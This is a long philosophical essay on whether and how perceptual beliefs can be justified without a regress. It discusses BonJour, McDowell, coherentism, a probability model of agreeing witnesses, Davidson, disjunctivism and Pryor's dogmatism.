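BonJour's 1978 argument that no belief about the world could be basic has a similar requirement at its centre. Suppose your belief that the window is wet is basic. Something must make it so, since not every belief is. Perhaps it is basic because it came straight from looking. BonJour calls the special feature, whatever it is, φ. He argues that the following argument must then be available:

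1. My belief that the window is wet has feature φ.
2. Beliefs with feature φ are very likely to be true.
3. So my belief that the window is wet is very likely to be true.

His reason is that justification is worth having only because it leads to truth. If φ had no connection with truth, a belief with φ would be no better than one of Klein's Wednesday beliefs. BonJour adds that you have to grasp the argument yourself for it to justify your belief, so you have to be justified in believing (1) and (2). You can't establish both by pure thought, because then you could find out by pure thought that a particular window is probably wet. At least one of them must be a belief about the world that needs its own justification. So your belief about the window rests on another such belief and isn't basic.

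Most foundationalists can accept that φ has to be connected with truth, but it is contentious whether you have to know about the connection. Howard-Snyder makes the usual reply, that you can be justified without being able to show it. His two-year-old twins are surely justified in believing that the neighbour's dog is coming towards them, though they couldn't produce an argument for it. Adults, too, can be tongue-tied by shyness or shock without losing their justification.

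He also thinks that the requirement would lead to complete scepticism. If every justified belief needs a justified belief that it is likely to be true, then that second belief needs a third, and so on. Each would be more complicated than the one before, and nobody could understand more than the first few. This is a serious problem for BonJour, because a coherentist would face the same regress. On BonJour's view, the coherence of your beliefs helps to justify them only if you have some grasp of how well they fit together, and that grasp would need justifying too.

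BonJour would say that it is irresponsible to accept a belief without a good reason to think it true. But the twins don't seem to be neglecting anything. Externalists conclude that a belief's connection with truth can justify it whether or not the believer knows about that connection. You could also take a position between the two, that a believer needs some basis for the belief, but this can be the experience itself, without a further belief that such experiences are reliable.

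### What kind of state could do the job?

BonJour also has an argument against that position. Suppose your belief that the window is wet rests on a direct apprehension of the wet window. If the apprehension involves taking the window to be wet, it can support the belief, but it seems to need justification just as the belief did. If it doesn't, there is nothing to justify, but it is hard to see how it could give you a reason to think that the window is wet. Philosophers usually call this the Sellarsian dilemma, and BonJour suspected that something like it was implicit in Sellars's lectures.

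The obvious way to stop the regress is to posit a state that can justify beliefs without needing justification itself. BonJour thinks this is too easy, because the same move could stop any regress. For instance, one could end a regress of causes by positing "semi-events", which cause things but don't need causes. He also argues that no such state is possible, because a state can support a belief only if it represents something as true, and any state that does so needs justification itself.

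Some philosophers reply that an experience can have content without being like a judgement. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, you can't see *that* your cup is yellow unless you have the concept of yellow. But a child with no word or idea for a particular shade of yellow can still see that shade. An intentionalist can say that the child's experience represents the cup as having that shade, much as a photograph would, and is accurate or inaccurate depending on the cup's actual colour. Richard Heck argues that such a state can even be assertive, meaning that it presents the world as being a certain way, though it doesn't use concepts. If so, the experience bears on whether a belief is true, and Davidson was wrong to put sensory states in the same class as itches.

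McDowell objects that an experience without concepts might explain why your belief is a good one to have without being your *reason* for having it. He compares this to a skilled cyclist leaning as the road curves. The curve explains why leaning is right, but it normally isn't the cyclist's reason for leaning, because cyclists don't think about the mechanics of balance. The comparison seems unfair, though, because you do notice how the cup looks, while a cyclist may not notice the camber of the road at all.

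James Pryor, who thinks that experiences can justify beliefs without help from other beliefs, denies BonJour's claim that whatever asserts something needs justification. He argues that an experience isn't the kind of state that could be justified or unjustified. Beliefs need reasons because they should change when the reasons change. Once you have measured the Müller-Lyer lines, it is unreasonable to keep believing that they are unequal, but there is nothing unreasonable about their still *looking* unequal to you.

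The fact that a mental state needs no justification doesn't mean that it can justify a belief. You can entertain the thought that the moon is made of cheese without needing a reason, but, as Hannah Ginsborg (2006) points out in *Reasons for Belief*, doing so gives you no reason to think that the moon is edible. An experience must differ from an idle thought in some way that explains why it counts in favour of a belief. Pryor's supporters say that it does, because an experience presents things as actually being so. Ginsborg suspects that the difference could only be that people normally accept what they experience, which means that they believe it.

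### Two senses of "reason"

McDowell tries to escape the dilemma by arguing, in his 1994 book *Mind and World*, that experience involves concepts from the start. When you look at the window, your experience already has the content that it is wet, which you could go on to judge true. You have taken in a fact but haven't yet judged anything, and it is up to you whether to believe it. He thinks that if the world could only cause our thoughts and never give us reasons for them, thinking would be "frictionless spinning in a void", and we couldn't understand how beliefs can be about the world at all.

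One of McDowell's examples is a man who sees a green tie but doesn't believe it is green, because he thinks the shop lights make colours impossible to tell. Later he finds out the lights were normal, and says he was seeing the tie to be green all along. According to McDowell, the man had a reason to believe it was green at the time but didn't use it. McDowell also thinks it is plain common sense that experiences are reasons. If someone asks why you think a box is square, you may well say, "Because it looks square."

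Ginsborg replies that this proves nothing against Davidson, because "reason" has two senses. Suppose you believe that the food in the freezer will melt because someone left the door open. In one sense, your reason is the fact that the door is open, which you would mention if you were defending your belief. If the door is shut, you have no reason of this kind. But someone trying to understand why you are worried could still say that you have a reason, namely your *belief* that the door is open. In this second sense, a reason is a state of mind that makes your belief rational from your own point of view.

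Davidson's principle is about states of mind. He would agree that people mention how things look when they defend their beliefs, just as they mention wet streets. Mentioning a street doesn't make it a state of mind, so McDowell can't show that experiences are reasons in Davidson's sense by pointing out that we mention them.

Ginsborg says that a state of mind makes your belief rational only if, in having it, you take some fact to count in favour of the belief. In the freezer case, the fact is that the door is open. When the state of mind is an experience, McDowell thinks the fact is the very one you go on to believe, for example that the box is square. But you couldn't weigh that fact against other considerations. If you took it as a reason to believe that the box is square, it would settle the matter, and you would believe it. So someone who has the experience but withholds the belief isn't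 treating the fact as a reason.

It would be different if your reason were that the box *looks* square. You can weigh that against the memory of having measured it. But then, Ginsborg suggests, your belief about how the box looks seems to be what makes your other belief rational, which is what Davidson said.

McDowell can answer that the man in the shop had the green of the tie available to him, even if he didn't take advantage of it. Ginsborg thinks this condition is too weak. If you are so caught up in conversation that you don't notice a bowl of fruit on the table in front of you, the bowl is still available to you, since you only have to pay attention. If availability is enough, you have a reason to believe the bowl is there without having experienced it, and experience plays no part in explaining why you have that reason.

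I think Ginsborg's distinction is a real gain...

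## Could agreement among our beliefs be enough?

If only beliefs can justify beliefs, as Davidson held, then your reasons for believing that the window is wet must all be other beliefs of yours. Coherentists don't think this is a problem. Your belief about the window fits with your beliefs about the drumming on the roof, the morning's forecast and the dripping umbrella in the hall, and each of those fits with the rest. Coherentists hold that this mutual support justifies all of these beliefs together.

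### From a chain to a web

The regress argument assumes that justification runs in a line, from one belief to the next. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, coherentists reject this assumption. They hold that justification belongs primarily to a whole system of beliefs, and that a single belief is justified because of its place in the system. Otto Neurath, a member of the Vienna Circle, compared our beliefs to a ship that its crew must repair at sea, and W. V. Quine compared them to a web.

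Most coherentists today don't think that truth consists in coherence. Whether it is raining depends on the weather, not on how well your beliefs fit together. So coherentists have to explain why beliefs that fit together should be likely to be true.

Coherentists also have to say what it means for beliefs to fit together. Consistency isn't enough, since "it is raining" and "Paris is in France" are consistent but don't support each other. In the 1930s A. C. Ewing required each belief in a coherent set to follow logically from the others, which is too strict. Suppose you believe that John was at the scene of a robbery, that he owns the type of gun the robber used, and that he paid a large sum into his bank account the next day. These beliefs support one another, but none follows logically from the other two. C. I. Lewis proposed in 1946 that a set is coherent if each member is more probable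 given the rest, and the beliefs about John meet that condition.

In his 1985 book *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge*, BonJour held that the coherence of a set of beliefs depends on their consistency, the number and strength of the inferences linking them, and the absence of unexplained anomalies and of clusters cut off from the rest. He said little about how to weigh these factors against each other.

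### The fairy tale

The parts of a long, carefully written fairy tale can support one another as well as your beliefs about the rain do. In one such tale, the wolves have left the forest because the king hunted them, he hunted them because one of them killed his son, and the empty forest explains why the woodcutter's daughter can walk to the palace alone at night. You still have no reason to think that any of it happened. Lewis made the same point about novels and daydreams, whose coherence gives us no reason to accept their contents as fact.

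Philosophers call this the isolation objection. If coherence depends only on how beliefs relate to each other, it is hard to see why it should be evidence about the world. A related objection is that someone could write a second, equally coherent tale in which the wolves ate the king. If coherence were enough, a person who believed either tale would be justified, though both can't be true.

A coherentist may reply that the theory is about beliefs, and nobody believes fairy tales. But a person could come to believe one, and believing it would not make its parts fit together any better. The tale would still lack any input from the forest it describes.

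### BonJour's observation requirement

BonJour's remedy was to separate where a belief comes from and what justifies it. You look at your desk and find yourself believing that there is a red book on it. You didn't work this out from anything, so BonJour calls the belief "cognitively spontaneous". He still thought that only other beliefs could justify it. Haack (1992), in *Coherentism Discomposed*, sets out the justification he had in mind, which goes roughly as follows:

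1. I have a spontaneous belief, of the kind that comes from looking, that there is a red book on the desk.
2. The light is good and I am not on hallucinogenic drugs.
3. Spontaneous beliefs of this kind, in these conditions, are likely to be true.
4. So there is probably a red book on the desk.

BonJour had used this same argument from φ in 1978 to show that no belief about the world could be basic. Now he was using it to explain how observation works.

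BonJour added the Observation Requirement. For any beliefs in a system to be justified, the system must contain principles that attribute a high degree of reliability to a reasonable variety of spontaneous beliefs. The fairy tale contains no such principles, and someone who tried to live by it would keep forming spontaneous beliefs that conflicted with it, for instance on meeting a wolf. He argued that if a system keeps meeting the requirement and still stays coherent over a long period, the best explanation is that it roughly matches reality.

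Haack found that the requirement has two meanings. It could mean that you must *believe* that you have reliable spontaneous beliefs. But then a fairy tale can meet it if its author adds a chapter in which the narrator says that he often has spontaneous beliefs and that they are rarely wrong. Or it could mean that you must actually *have* spontaneous beliefs. That does bring in something from outside, but then justification no longer depends only on how your beliefs are related to each other, which was the point of coherentism. Haack noticed that BonJour slid from the first meaning to the second. He first wrote that the requirement guarantees "at least apparent input from the world", but 28 pages later he left out "at least apparent".

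BonJour eventually agreed. In *Haack on Justification and Experience* (BonJour 1997), he recalls answering the objection about rival systems by saying that a system counts only if people actually hold and apply it, and that an invented system would soon break down in use. But you find out whether you really have a spontaneous belief by being aware of your own mind, and a strict coherentist can't appeal to this awareness. The coherentist can appeal only to the further *belief* that you have the spontaneous belief, and an invented system can include that too. BonJour wrote that he had "somehow managed not to see" this. He concluded that no purely coherentist theory can guarantee input from the world, though he still thought that coherence would be a major part of the right theory.

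### Ten suspects

People often treat agreement as evidence, and often they are right to. Lewis's example was a group of rather unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. You might not believe any one of them, but their agreement would be a remarkable coincidence if the story were false. Lewis thought agreement could make the story credible only if each report had some credibility of its own. In 1985, BonJour held that Lewis had misunderstood his own example, and that agreement could make a story credible even if no report had any credibility to start with.

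A small model helps to settle their dispute. It is based on a case that Roche uses to discuss the dispute in *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*. One of ten people committed a crime, and each is equally likely to have done it. Each witness names one suspect. With probability *r* the witness names the culprit, and otherwise the witness is equally likely to name any of the nine innocent people. The witnesses don't confer.

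Two witnesses both name Smith. If Smith did it, the probability of this is *r*². If someone else did, each witness had to make the particular mistake of naming Smith, which has probability (1 − *r*)/9, so the probability that both did is (1 − *r*)²/81. To begin with, it is nine times as likely that someone else did it as that Smith did. Putting these together, the probability that Smith is guilty is

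*r*² / (*r*² + (1 − *r*)²/9).

Here is how it changes as more witnesses name him:

| Chance that each witness is right | One report | Two agree | Three agree | Five agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 | over 0.99 |

A witness who is right one time in ten does no better than someone drawing one of ten names from a hat. Agreement between such witnesses is not evidence, and Roche points out that even if twenty of them named Smith, the probability that he is guilty would stay at 0.10. Twenty people all drawing Smith's name would be an astonishing coincidence, but it would be just as unlikely if he were guilty as if he were innocent.

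Witnesses who are right one time in five are only a little better, and four out of five of their reports are false. But once five of them have named Smith, he is probably guilty. So BonJour was right that agreement can make a claim probable even when each report is more likely to be false than true. He was wrong to think that such reports have no credibility, because with ten suspects, being right one time in five is twice as good as guessing. He was also wrong to think that agreement among habitual liars would eventually show that they were telling the truth. In the top row of the table, where witnesses do worse than chance, each new report naming Smith makes it *less* likely that he did it.

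Roche reports Tomoji Shogenji and Erik Olsson's diagnosis of why this is easy to miss. If you know nothing about a witness, it seems natural to think that they are as likely to be a liar as a truth-teller. But that assumption puts them in the bottom row, where two reports are enough to make Smith's guilt 90 per cent likely. When there are nine ways to lie, a witness with no credibility is nine times as likely to be a liar as a truth-teller.

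The witnesses' independence matters as much as their credibility. Suppose each witness is right one time in five, but the second repeats whatever the first says. If the first names Smith, the second will too, whether or not Smith did it, so the probability that he did it stays at 0.20.

The same goes for the senses. If the window looks, sounds and feels wet, the agreement among these three reports is strong evidence if each sense does better than chance and they don't all go wrong together. When Bob hallucinated a cup of coffee, hallucinating the feel of it too would not have helped him, because one disturbance in his brain could have produced both experiences, like one witness copying another. A deceiving demon would likewise be the single source of everything your senses reported.

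### Can probability theory refute coherentism?

The result for witnesses who do no better than chance holds much more generally. Huemer published a proof in 1997 and Olsson a more general one in 2002. If a report leaves the probability of a claim unchanged, the report is equally likely whether the claim is true or false. Suppose this holds for two reports, and that they are independent in the sense that, once it is settled whether the claim is true, neither report makes the other more or less likely. The probability of getting both reports is then the product of their separate probabilities, which is the same whether the claim is true or false. So the two reports together also leave the claim's probability unchanged.

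Even when every report has some credibility, a more coherent set of reports is not always more likely to be true than a less coherent one, other things being equal. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in 2003 that this is so however coherence is measured. They found two sets of three claims, one of which is more probable when the sources are less reliable and the other when they are more reliable. So whichever set a measure ranks as more coherent, the other is more likely to be true at some level of reliability. Olsson proved a similar result in 2005 for two witnesses who say the same thing.

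These later results weaken the case for coherence less than they seem to. Staffan Angere's computer simulations suggest that, on almost all the measures of coherence philosophers take seriously, the more coherent set of beliefs is usually the more probable. Coherence can therefore still be a sign of probability, even if it is sometimes misleading. The earlier result matters more for the regress because it concerns whether agreement can produce support where there was none.

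Huemer later decided that his own proof did not refute coherentism. In *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, he explains that he assumed independence to rule out witnesses who copy each other, and that a weaker assumption will do. Given that the first witness has named Smith, it is enough that the second is more likely to name him if he did it than if he didn't.

For example, suppose that both witnesses work in the same office. There is one chance in ten that everybody there always tells the truth. Otherwise everybody there lies, and each person picks an innocent suspect at random. One report naming Smith leaves his probability of guilt unchanged at 0.10, but if two people from the office name him, it rises to 0.50. Liars would probably have picked different people, so the agreement is evidence that the office is honest.

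This looks like the result BonJour wanted, but oddly, the probability that Smith did it also rises, to about 0.11, if *neither* witness names him. Huemer proved that something like this always happens under these assumptions. He thinks coherentists should avoid it by taking "a single report is worth nothing" to mean that the probability stays the same when one witness names Smith and the other does not. That change makes the coherentist's claims consistent with probability theory, though Huemer still doesn't find coherentism plausible. Olsson objects in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the change requires giving up the usual definitions of independence and of lack of support, which work well everywhere else.

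The office example also suggests that coherence alone is not enough. The agreement was evidence only because you already allowed one chance in ten that the whole office was honest. If you had been sure that they were all liars, two reports naming Smith would have cleared him. A coherentist who argues this way needs a reason to give the senses some initial chance of being reliable, and that reason can't come from how well their reports agree.

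Ted Poston, who defends a form of coherentism, accepts that something has to supply this starting point. According to a discussion of his book in Syndicate's *Reason and Explanation*, he thinks that believing something already gives it a little merit, which coherence can increase. But then someone who believes the fairy tale has a little support for every sentence in it, and coherence can increase that support because the sentences fit together very well.

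### Why Davidson thought most beliefs must be true

Davidson also wanted to show that coherent beliefs are likely to be true, but he started from what it takes to have a belief at all. In *A coherence theory of truth and knowledge*, he asks how you could find out what someone believes if you didn't know a word of their language. You might notice that they agree to a certain sentence whenever a rabbit runs past. You could work out what they believed from what the sentence meant, or what it meant from what they believed, but at the start you know neither.

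Davidson thinks you can start interpreting a speaker only by assuming that they are mostly right about plain things, and so taking the sentence to be about rabbits. This is the principle of charity. If the speaker might be wrong about nearly everything, you could take the sentence to mean anything. So in the simplest cases, a belief is about whatever regularly causes it. A belief that regularly came about when the sun shone, and never when it rained, would be a belief about sunshine rather than a mostly false belief about rain.

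If that is right, the sceptic can't suppose that all your beliefs are false at once. Any one of them may be false, but only if others are true, because those others make it the belief it is. Davidson concludes that each of your beliefs has a presumption in its favour, and that this presumption is stronger the more the belief coheres with the rest.

One objection is that an interpreter and a speaker could understand each other perfectly and still share the same mistakes. Davidson's first answer was to imagine an omniscient interpreter, who knows everything about the world and about what would make the speaker agree to any sentence. This interpreter would use the same method as anyone else and would therefore find the speaker mostly right. Since the omniscient interpreter's beliefs are all true, the speaker would in fact be mostly right.

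Barry Stroud thinks that the way interpretation works doesn't show that our beliefs are mostly true. Interpreters have to *take* the people they interpret to be mostly right, but those people could still be mostly wrong. An omniscient interpreter would rule this out only if it could interpret us in the same way, and a sceptic has no reason to grant that it could. Davidson later said that the omniscient interpreter did not help his case, and that he regretted his use of science fiction.

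In later work Davidson relied more on an idea he called triangulation. Your belief that it is raining is caused by the rain, but also by the water running down the glass, the light reaching your eyes and the signals travelling to your brain. So what makes it about the rain and not your retinas? Davidson thinks nothing could settle this for a creature on its own. But if two people respond to the same thing, and each notices the other responding, the cause they share lies where their lines of sight meet, out in the world. On this view you couldn't have thoughts at all without other people and a world you share with them.

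Sosa (2003), in *Davidson's Epistemology*, describes a case that this argument doesn't cover. While you slept last night, someone took control of your brain wirelessly, and they have been feeding it signals since you woke up. You learned what rain is from years of real rain, so your beliefs have the same content as before, and most of what you believe about the world in general is still true. But your beliefs that it is raining, that the window is wet and that there is coffee in front of you are all false. This differs from the case of a brain that has always been in a vat, where Davidson could say that its beliefs are about whatever has regularly caused them there.

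Davidson may have shown that you couldn't always have been wrong about everything, but that wouldn't settle whether the window you are looking at is wet now. Sosa also points out that if every belief gets a presumption in its favour, the astrologer's beliefs get one as well as the astronomer's, so something else must distinguish them.

He raises a further problem, which Davidson came to accept. If the reason to trust your beliefs is Davidson's argument, only people who know the argument have that reason. Davidson's final view was that we are justified in our perceptual beliefs even if we have never heard the argument, and that "the underlying source of justification is not itself a reason". Sosa notes that this brings Davidson close to the externalists. Davidson also came to regret calling his view a coherence theory, since what mattered in it was how beliefs get their content.

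### Adding experiences to the web

If the trouble with coherentism is that it leaves out the world, one solution is to require our beliefs to cohere with our experiences as well as with each other. Coherentists have usually rejected this solution for fear of becoming foundationalists. If the window's looking wet gives any support by itself to your belief that it is wet, that belief has some justification that doesn't come from other beliefs, and the regress can end there.

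Jonathan Kvanvig, in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on coherentism, argues that the fear is misplaced. A coherentist can say that an experience is *necessary* for a belief like yours to be justified, but gives the belief no support until it combines with the rest of what you believe. This is possible in principle. You learn nothing about how warm a room is from seeing the number 68 on a strange dial, or from being told only that the dial is a Fahrenheit thermometer. From the two together, you learn that the room is comfortable.

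Kvanvig's proposal differs noticeably from foundationalism only in unusual cases, such as that of a small child who sees water running down the glass but has hardly any other beliefs for the sight to combine with. A foundationalist can say that the child is justified in believing that the window is wet, but it is hard to see how the child could be on Kvanvig's proposal. For most people, who have plenty of other beliefs, the two theories give much the same answers. Both reject Davidson's principle, because they count something that isn't a belief as part of what justifies your belief about the window. By that standard, the belief has an external ground.

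Haack draws a different conclusion, which she calls foundherentism. She compares our beliefs to the entries in a crossword, where a good entry has to fit both its clue and the entries that cross it. Experience corresponds to the clues, and other beliefs to the crossing entries. The fairy tale is like a grid in which all the words cross properly but none of them answers its clue.

One alternative is a foundationalism on which experience gives some beliefs a little initial support and coherence then strengthens it, much as in the witness model. Haack argues in *Reply to BonJour* (1997) that this makes no sense. If your other beliefs affect how well justified you are in thinking that there is a dog in the room, she sees no reason to ignore them when working out the initial support. Nobody could have that belief without others about dogs or about recognising familiar animals.

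The witness model gives a partial answer to this. You can ask how reliable a witness is before you ask whether anyone else agrees, even though you need a good deal of knowledge to understand the witness. Similarly, you may need your other beliefs about dogs only to *have* the belief, not to justify it, just as you needed the picture book to learn what rain is. But Haack can reply that *r* is simply given in the model, whereas in real life your estimate of how far to trust a glimpse of something at dusk depends on what you know about dusk and your own eyes.

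Haack's theory still has to explain how an experience can support a belief, and BonJour thought she had only stipulated an answer. When he looked out at a room full of people, it seemed obvious to him that the patterns of colour and shape were his main reason for believing that people were there, though he hadn't first described the patterns to himself. He seemed to be relying confidently on some connection between how things look and what to believe, but he couldn't put it into words and had no account of what could justify relying on it.

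## Does seeing the world directly give us grounds for belief?

BonJour couldn't say what connected the colours and shapes he saw with his belief that there were people in the room. Direct realists answer that he saw the people themselves, so he didn't need a further reason to link his experience to them.

The answer is complicated because philosophers use "direct realism" for two views. One is about perception, that we perceive external things without first perceiving something mental. The other is about justification, that the beliefs we form by perceiving external things are basic, meaning that they need no support from other beliefs. Koons (2015), in *A Fatal Dilemma for Direct Realist Foundationalism*, takes people who hold the view about justification to be committed to the view about perception. But you can hold either without the other. You could think that you see a wet window by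 way of an inner image, but that your mind moves from the image to the window automatically and your belief about the window is basic. Or you could think that you see the window itself, but that you aren't justified in believing it is wet until you have a reason to think that you aren't hallucinating.

Brogaard and Gatzia point out in *Dogmatism, Seemings, and Non-Deductive Inferential Justification* that the view about justification has appealed mainly to philosophers who think that experience represents the world. These philosophers usually allow that you could have the same experience even if nothing were there.

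A view about what perception is doesn't by itself explain how perception justifies belief. Suppose Alice sees a cup of coffee and Bob hallucinates one, and Alice's experience includes the cup itself while Bob's doesn't. Then they are in different mental states, and if experiences are evidence, they have different evidence. But different evidence can support the same conclusion. As Lyons says in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a direct realist could hold that each of them is entitled to conclude only that they are either seeing a cup or hallucinating one. Something else has to explain why Alice's state supports more than that.

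### The argument from hallucination

The strictest direct realists are naive realists. They think that when you look at the wet window, the window is part of your experience, so you couldn't have that experience without it. Huemer's direct realism is less strict, since he thinks you could have the same experience with no window there.

Illusions don't trouble naive realists much. Bill Brewer, who defends a view of this kind in *Perception and its Objects* (2011), thinks a thing can look a certain way because, from where you are, it resembles things that really are that way. The light from a straight stick standing in water reaches your eyes much as it would from a bent stick in the air. So the stick looks bent, but you still see the stick itself.

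In a hallucination there may be no stick at all. The argument from hallucination goes as follows:

1. You could have a hallucination that you couldn't tell apart from seeing the wet window, when there is no window there.
2. The window is then no part of your experience.
3. Experiences that you can't tell apart are experiences of the same kind.
4. So the window is no part of your experience when you do see it.

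Disjunctivists reject step 3. They say that whenever it looks to you as if the window is wet, *either* you are seeing a wet window *or* you are having a hallucination that you can't tell from seeing one. This disjunction gives them their name. They see no need for an experience that the two cases share, since things can differ even when you can't tell them apart. Identical twins are two people, and Austin's piece of soap looked just like a lemon but was still soap.

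M. G. F. Martin, himself a disjunctivist, saw that his opponents could strengthen their case by appealing to causes. If a surgeon made your brain do exactly what it does when you see the wet window, but with your eyes shut, you would hallucinate a wet window. The hallucination needs nothing outside your head, so your brain's activity is enough to produce it. Your brain is active in exactly the same way when you really see the window, so it should produce an experience of that kind then too. Whatever the hallucination consists of, it is enough to explain why a window looks wet to you, why you believe it is wet and why you fetch a towel. If the same thing is present when you really see the window, it can explain all of this then too, and the window's being part of your experience, as the naive realist claims it is, seems to explain nothing.

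Martin denies that the hallucination has a nature of its own that could compete with seeing. He thinks we can say only that you couldn't tell it by reflection from seeing a wet window. Seeing a wet window has this property too, but that doesn't make the seeing redundant, since the property explains your behaviour only because of what seeing a window does. Similarly, a good forged banknote will buy bread because shopkeepers can't tell it from a real one. Shopkeepers can't tell one real note from another either, but being real still makes a difference to what money can do, because forgeries work only by passing for real notes.

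This answer is clever, but many philosophers find it hard to believe that there is so little to say about hallucination. A person who hallucinates a wet window seems to be in some positive state that a scientist might describe, and this state seems to make them fetch the towel. The answer also needs care with animals. A dog that hallucinates a rabbit can't reflect on its experiences, so in one sense it can't tell this hallucination from seeing a rabbit, but in that sense it can't tell it from seeing a bus either.

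### A reason that only Alice has

If naive realism is true, Alice has something that Bob lacks, and McDowell has argued since 1982 that it is a better *reason* for belief. If seeing the cup gave Alice no better grounds than Bob has, her grounds would be neutral between there being a cup and there being none. They then couldn't justify her belief that there is one, at least not without a lot of help from what she already knows. So McDowell thinks that when perception goes well, the cup itself is open to view, and Alice's reason for believing that there is a cup is that she *sees that* there is one.

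Duncan Pritchard defends a view of this kind, called epistemological disjunctivism. The view is attractive because Alice's reason guarantees that her belief is true, and she can become aware of that reason by reflecting and give it to anyone who asks. The guarantee holds because nobody can see that there is a cup when there isn't one. Externalists usually secure a connection with the truth by giving up the demand that believers be able to tell what justifies their beliefs, but Pritchard hopes to keep both the connection and the demand.

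McDowell's argument depends on the step from "compatible with both" to "neutral between them", and this step is doubtful. A wet street is compatible with both rain and a street-cleaning lorry, but it still favours rain. McDowell could answer that the street favours rain only because you know how often it rains and how often streets get cleaned, which is the help from background knowledge that he mentions. His opponents think an experience can favour the presence of a cup without such help.

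It may also seem that Alice can learn too much by reflecting. If she can tell by reflection that she sees that there is a cup, and she knows that seeing this requires a cup, then she can work out that there is a cup without looking. Pritchard replies that she did have to look, since looking gave her the reason she is reflecting on. Bob could reflect just as carefully and wrongly conclude that he, too, sees that there is a cup. But his mistake may not count against Alice. Drunk drivers often believe that they are sober, and it doesn't follow that a sober driver can't tell that she is sober.

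A harder question is what "seeing that" amounts to. In a well-known example, a woman drives through a district where, unknown to her, the locals have put up dozens of barn fronts with nothing behind them. By chance she looks at the only real barn. Most philosophers think she doesn't *know* that it is a barn, because she would have believed the same of any of the fakes. Does she *see that* it is a barn?

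- If she does, then seeing that something is so is different from knowing it, and it can be what knowledge rests on. But then it is a reason that someone can have, and use, and still not know.
- If she doesn't, as McDowell holds, then seeing that something is so begins to look like just one way of knowing it. Alice's answer, "I see that there is a cup", then tells us that she knows and how she found out, but it doesn't give a ground for her knowledge. And since knowing involves believing, it wouldn't take us outside her beliefs.

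### What Bob has

The most common objection to Pritchard and McDowell is that they are unfair to Bob. It looks to him exactly as if there is a cup of coffee in front of him, and he has no reason to suspect anything. Nobody would call him unreasonable for reaching out to drink from it. Suppose that Alice's cup vanishes at half past ten, and that at the same moment a surgeon makes everything look to her as it did before. It would be odd to say that she should then change her mind, or even that she becomes less reasonable.

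According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers who agree that Alice has a special reason disagree about whether Bob has any justification. Alex Byrne thinks that a hallucinator has none. Timothy Williamson thinks that a sophisticated enough hallucinator knows by introspection how things *look*, and can infer from this how they probably are. This gives Bob some justification, but it makes his belief the conclusion of an argument that a hallucinating toddler couldn't produce.

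Others say that Bob's belief isn't justified but that he has an excellent excuse for it. This explains why Bob is blameless, but someone hypnotized into believing that there is a cup in the next room, with no memory of the hypnosis, may be blameless too. Bob seems better off than that person in a way that an excuse doesn't explain. He is responding to how things look as people should, and he would be doing something wrong if he believed that there was *no* cup in front of him.

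Susanna Schellenberg argues that Bob has some evidence and Alice has more. She thinks that whenever it perceptually seems to you that something is so, you have *phenomenal evidence* for it. When you succeed in perceiving that it is so, you have *factive evidence* as well. She explains both kinds in terms of our capacities to perceive. Alice and Bob both exercise these capacities, but only Alice succeeds in picking out a cup. So both have reason to believe that there is coffee, but only Alice has the kind of justification that knowledge requires.

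This fits what most people want to say about the pair, and it is close to what cubefox said about them on LessWrong. But it explains knowledge and reasonable belief differently, which matters for the regress. If Bob is reasonable in believing that there is a cup, his phenomenal evidence makes him so, and Alice has the same phenomenal evidence. Her contact with the cup explains why she knows, but her belief would have been reasonable without it. So to understand what makes perceptual beliefs reasonable, we need to know how the mere appearance of a cup can support the belief that there is one.

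### Believing what you seem to see

The most influential recent answer is that nothing further needs to connect the two. Pryor (2000), in *The Skeptic and the Dogmatist*, calls his view dogmatism, which is a misleading name for a view on which almost any perceptual belief could turn out to be wrong. He holds roughly the following principle:

*If you have an experience as of something's being so, you thereby have justification for believing that it is so, unless other evidence defeats it.*

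The justification is immediate, meaning that it doesn't rest on your justification for believing anything else. You don't need to have checked your eyesight, to have a theory of perception or to have noticed that you are having an experience. On Pryor's view, you don't infer that the window is wet from the premise "It looks to me as if the window is wet". He compares perceiving with having a justified belief that it is cold and wet. That belief justifies you in believing that it is cold, without a further premise about which beliefs you have. In the same way, he thinks, having the experience is enough to justify you in believing that the window is wet.

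Whether a justification is immediate depends on where it comes from, not on how quickly you form the belief or how firmly you hold it. If Pryor glances at his fuel gauge and at once thinks he is out of petrol, his justification still rests on his justification for believing that the gauge reads "E", even if he never stops to think about the gauge. An immediately justified belief can also be uncertain, and coherence with your other beliefs can add to its support. Dogmatists can therefore accept much of what coherentists say about the value of agreement, but they deny that all justification comes from it.

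The word "unless" allows for defeaters, and Pryor lists several kinds. In the case of the window:

- You may have evidence that the belief is false. You run a finger down the glass and it comes away dry.
- You may have evidence that looking can't settle the matter, for example that the pane is made of rippled glass that looks the same wet or dry.
- You may have evidence that your senses are faulty, perhaps because the optician has just put drops in your eyes.
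- You may have evidence that explains the appearance in some other way, such as that a film crew has sprayed the window with varnish.

You have to lack such evidence, but you don't also need evidence that there is none. Pryor thinks that if a message ran along the bottom of your visual field saying you were a brain in a vat, you would have to rule that out before you could trust your eyes. You don't have to rule it out until something like that happens. He also stipulates that a sceptic's argument doesn't count as a defeater, because he uses the word only for the sort of evidence that scientists and ordinary people use. If the sceptic is right, you never had any justification for the argument to defeat.

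The regress would stop here. You believe that it is raining because you believe that the window is wet, and you are justified in believing that the window is wet because of how it looks, which isn't a belief. On this view, the Metaevidential Principle, which requires you to have a good reason to think that appearances are accurate, is false. Pryor aims to show non-sceptics that they can keep their ordinary view of perception and still explain where the sceptic's argument goes wrong. He doesn't claim to have refuted the sceptic on terms that a sceptic would accept.

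Huemer's version, phenomenal conservatism, is broader. It covers everything that seems to you to be so, whether you seem to see it, seem to remember it or find it obvious when you think about it. If it seems to you that you locked the door, or that nothing can be red and green all over, you have some reason to believe it.

### How much can an experience tell you?

Dogmatists have to decide which beliefs experience supports immediately. Pryor doesn't think his experience alone justifies him in believing that a car is a Honda Accord. Huemer says that his experience of looking at a tomato supports the belief that something red and round is there, and that he relies on background beliefs to conclude that it is a tomato. Pryor leaves it to psychologists to find out whether our experiences represent hands or only flesh-coloured surfaces of a certain shape.

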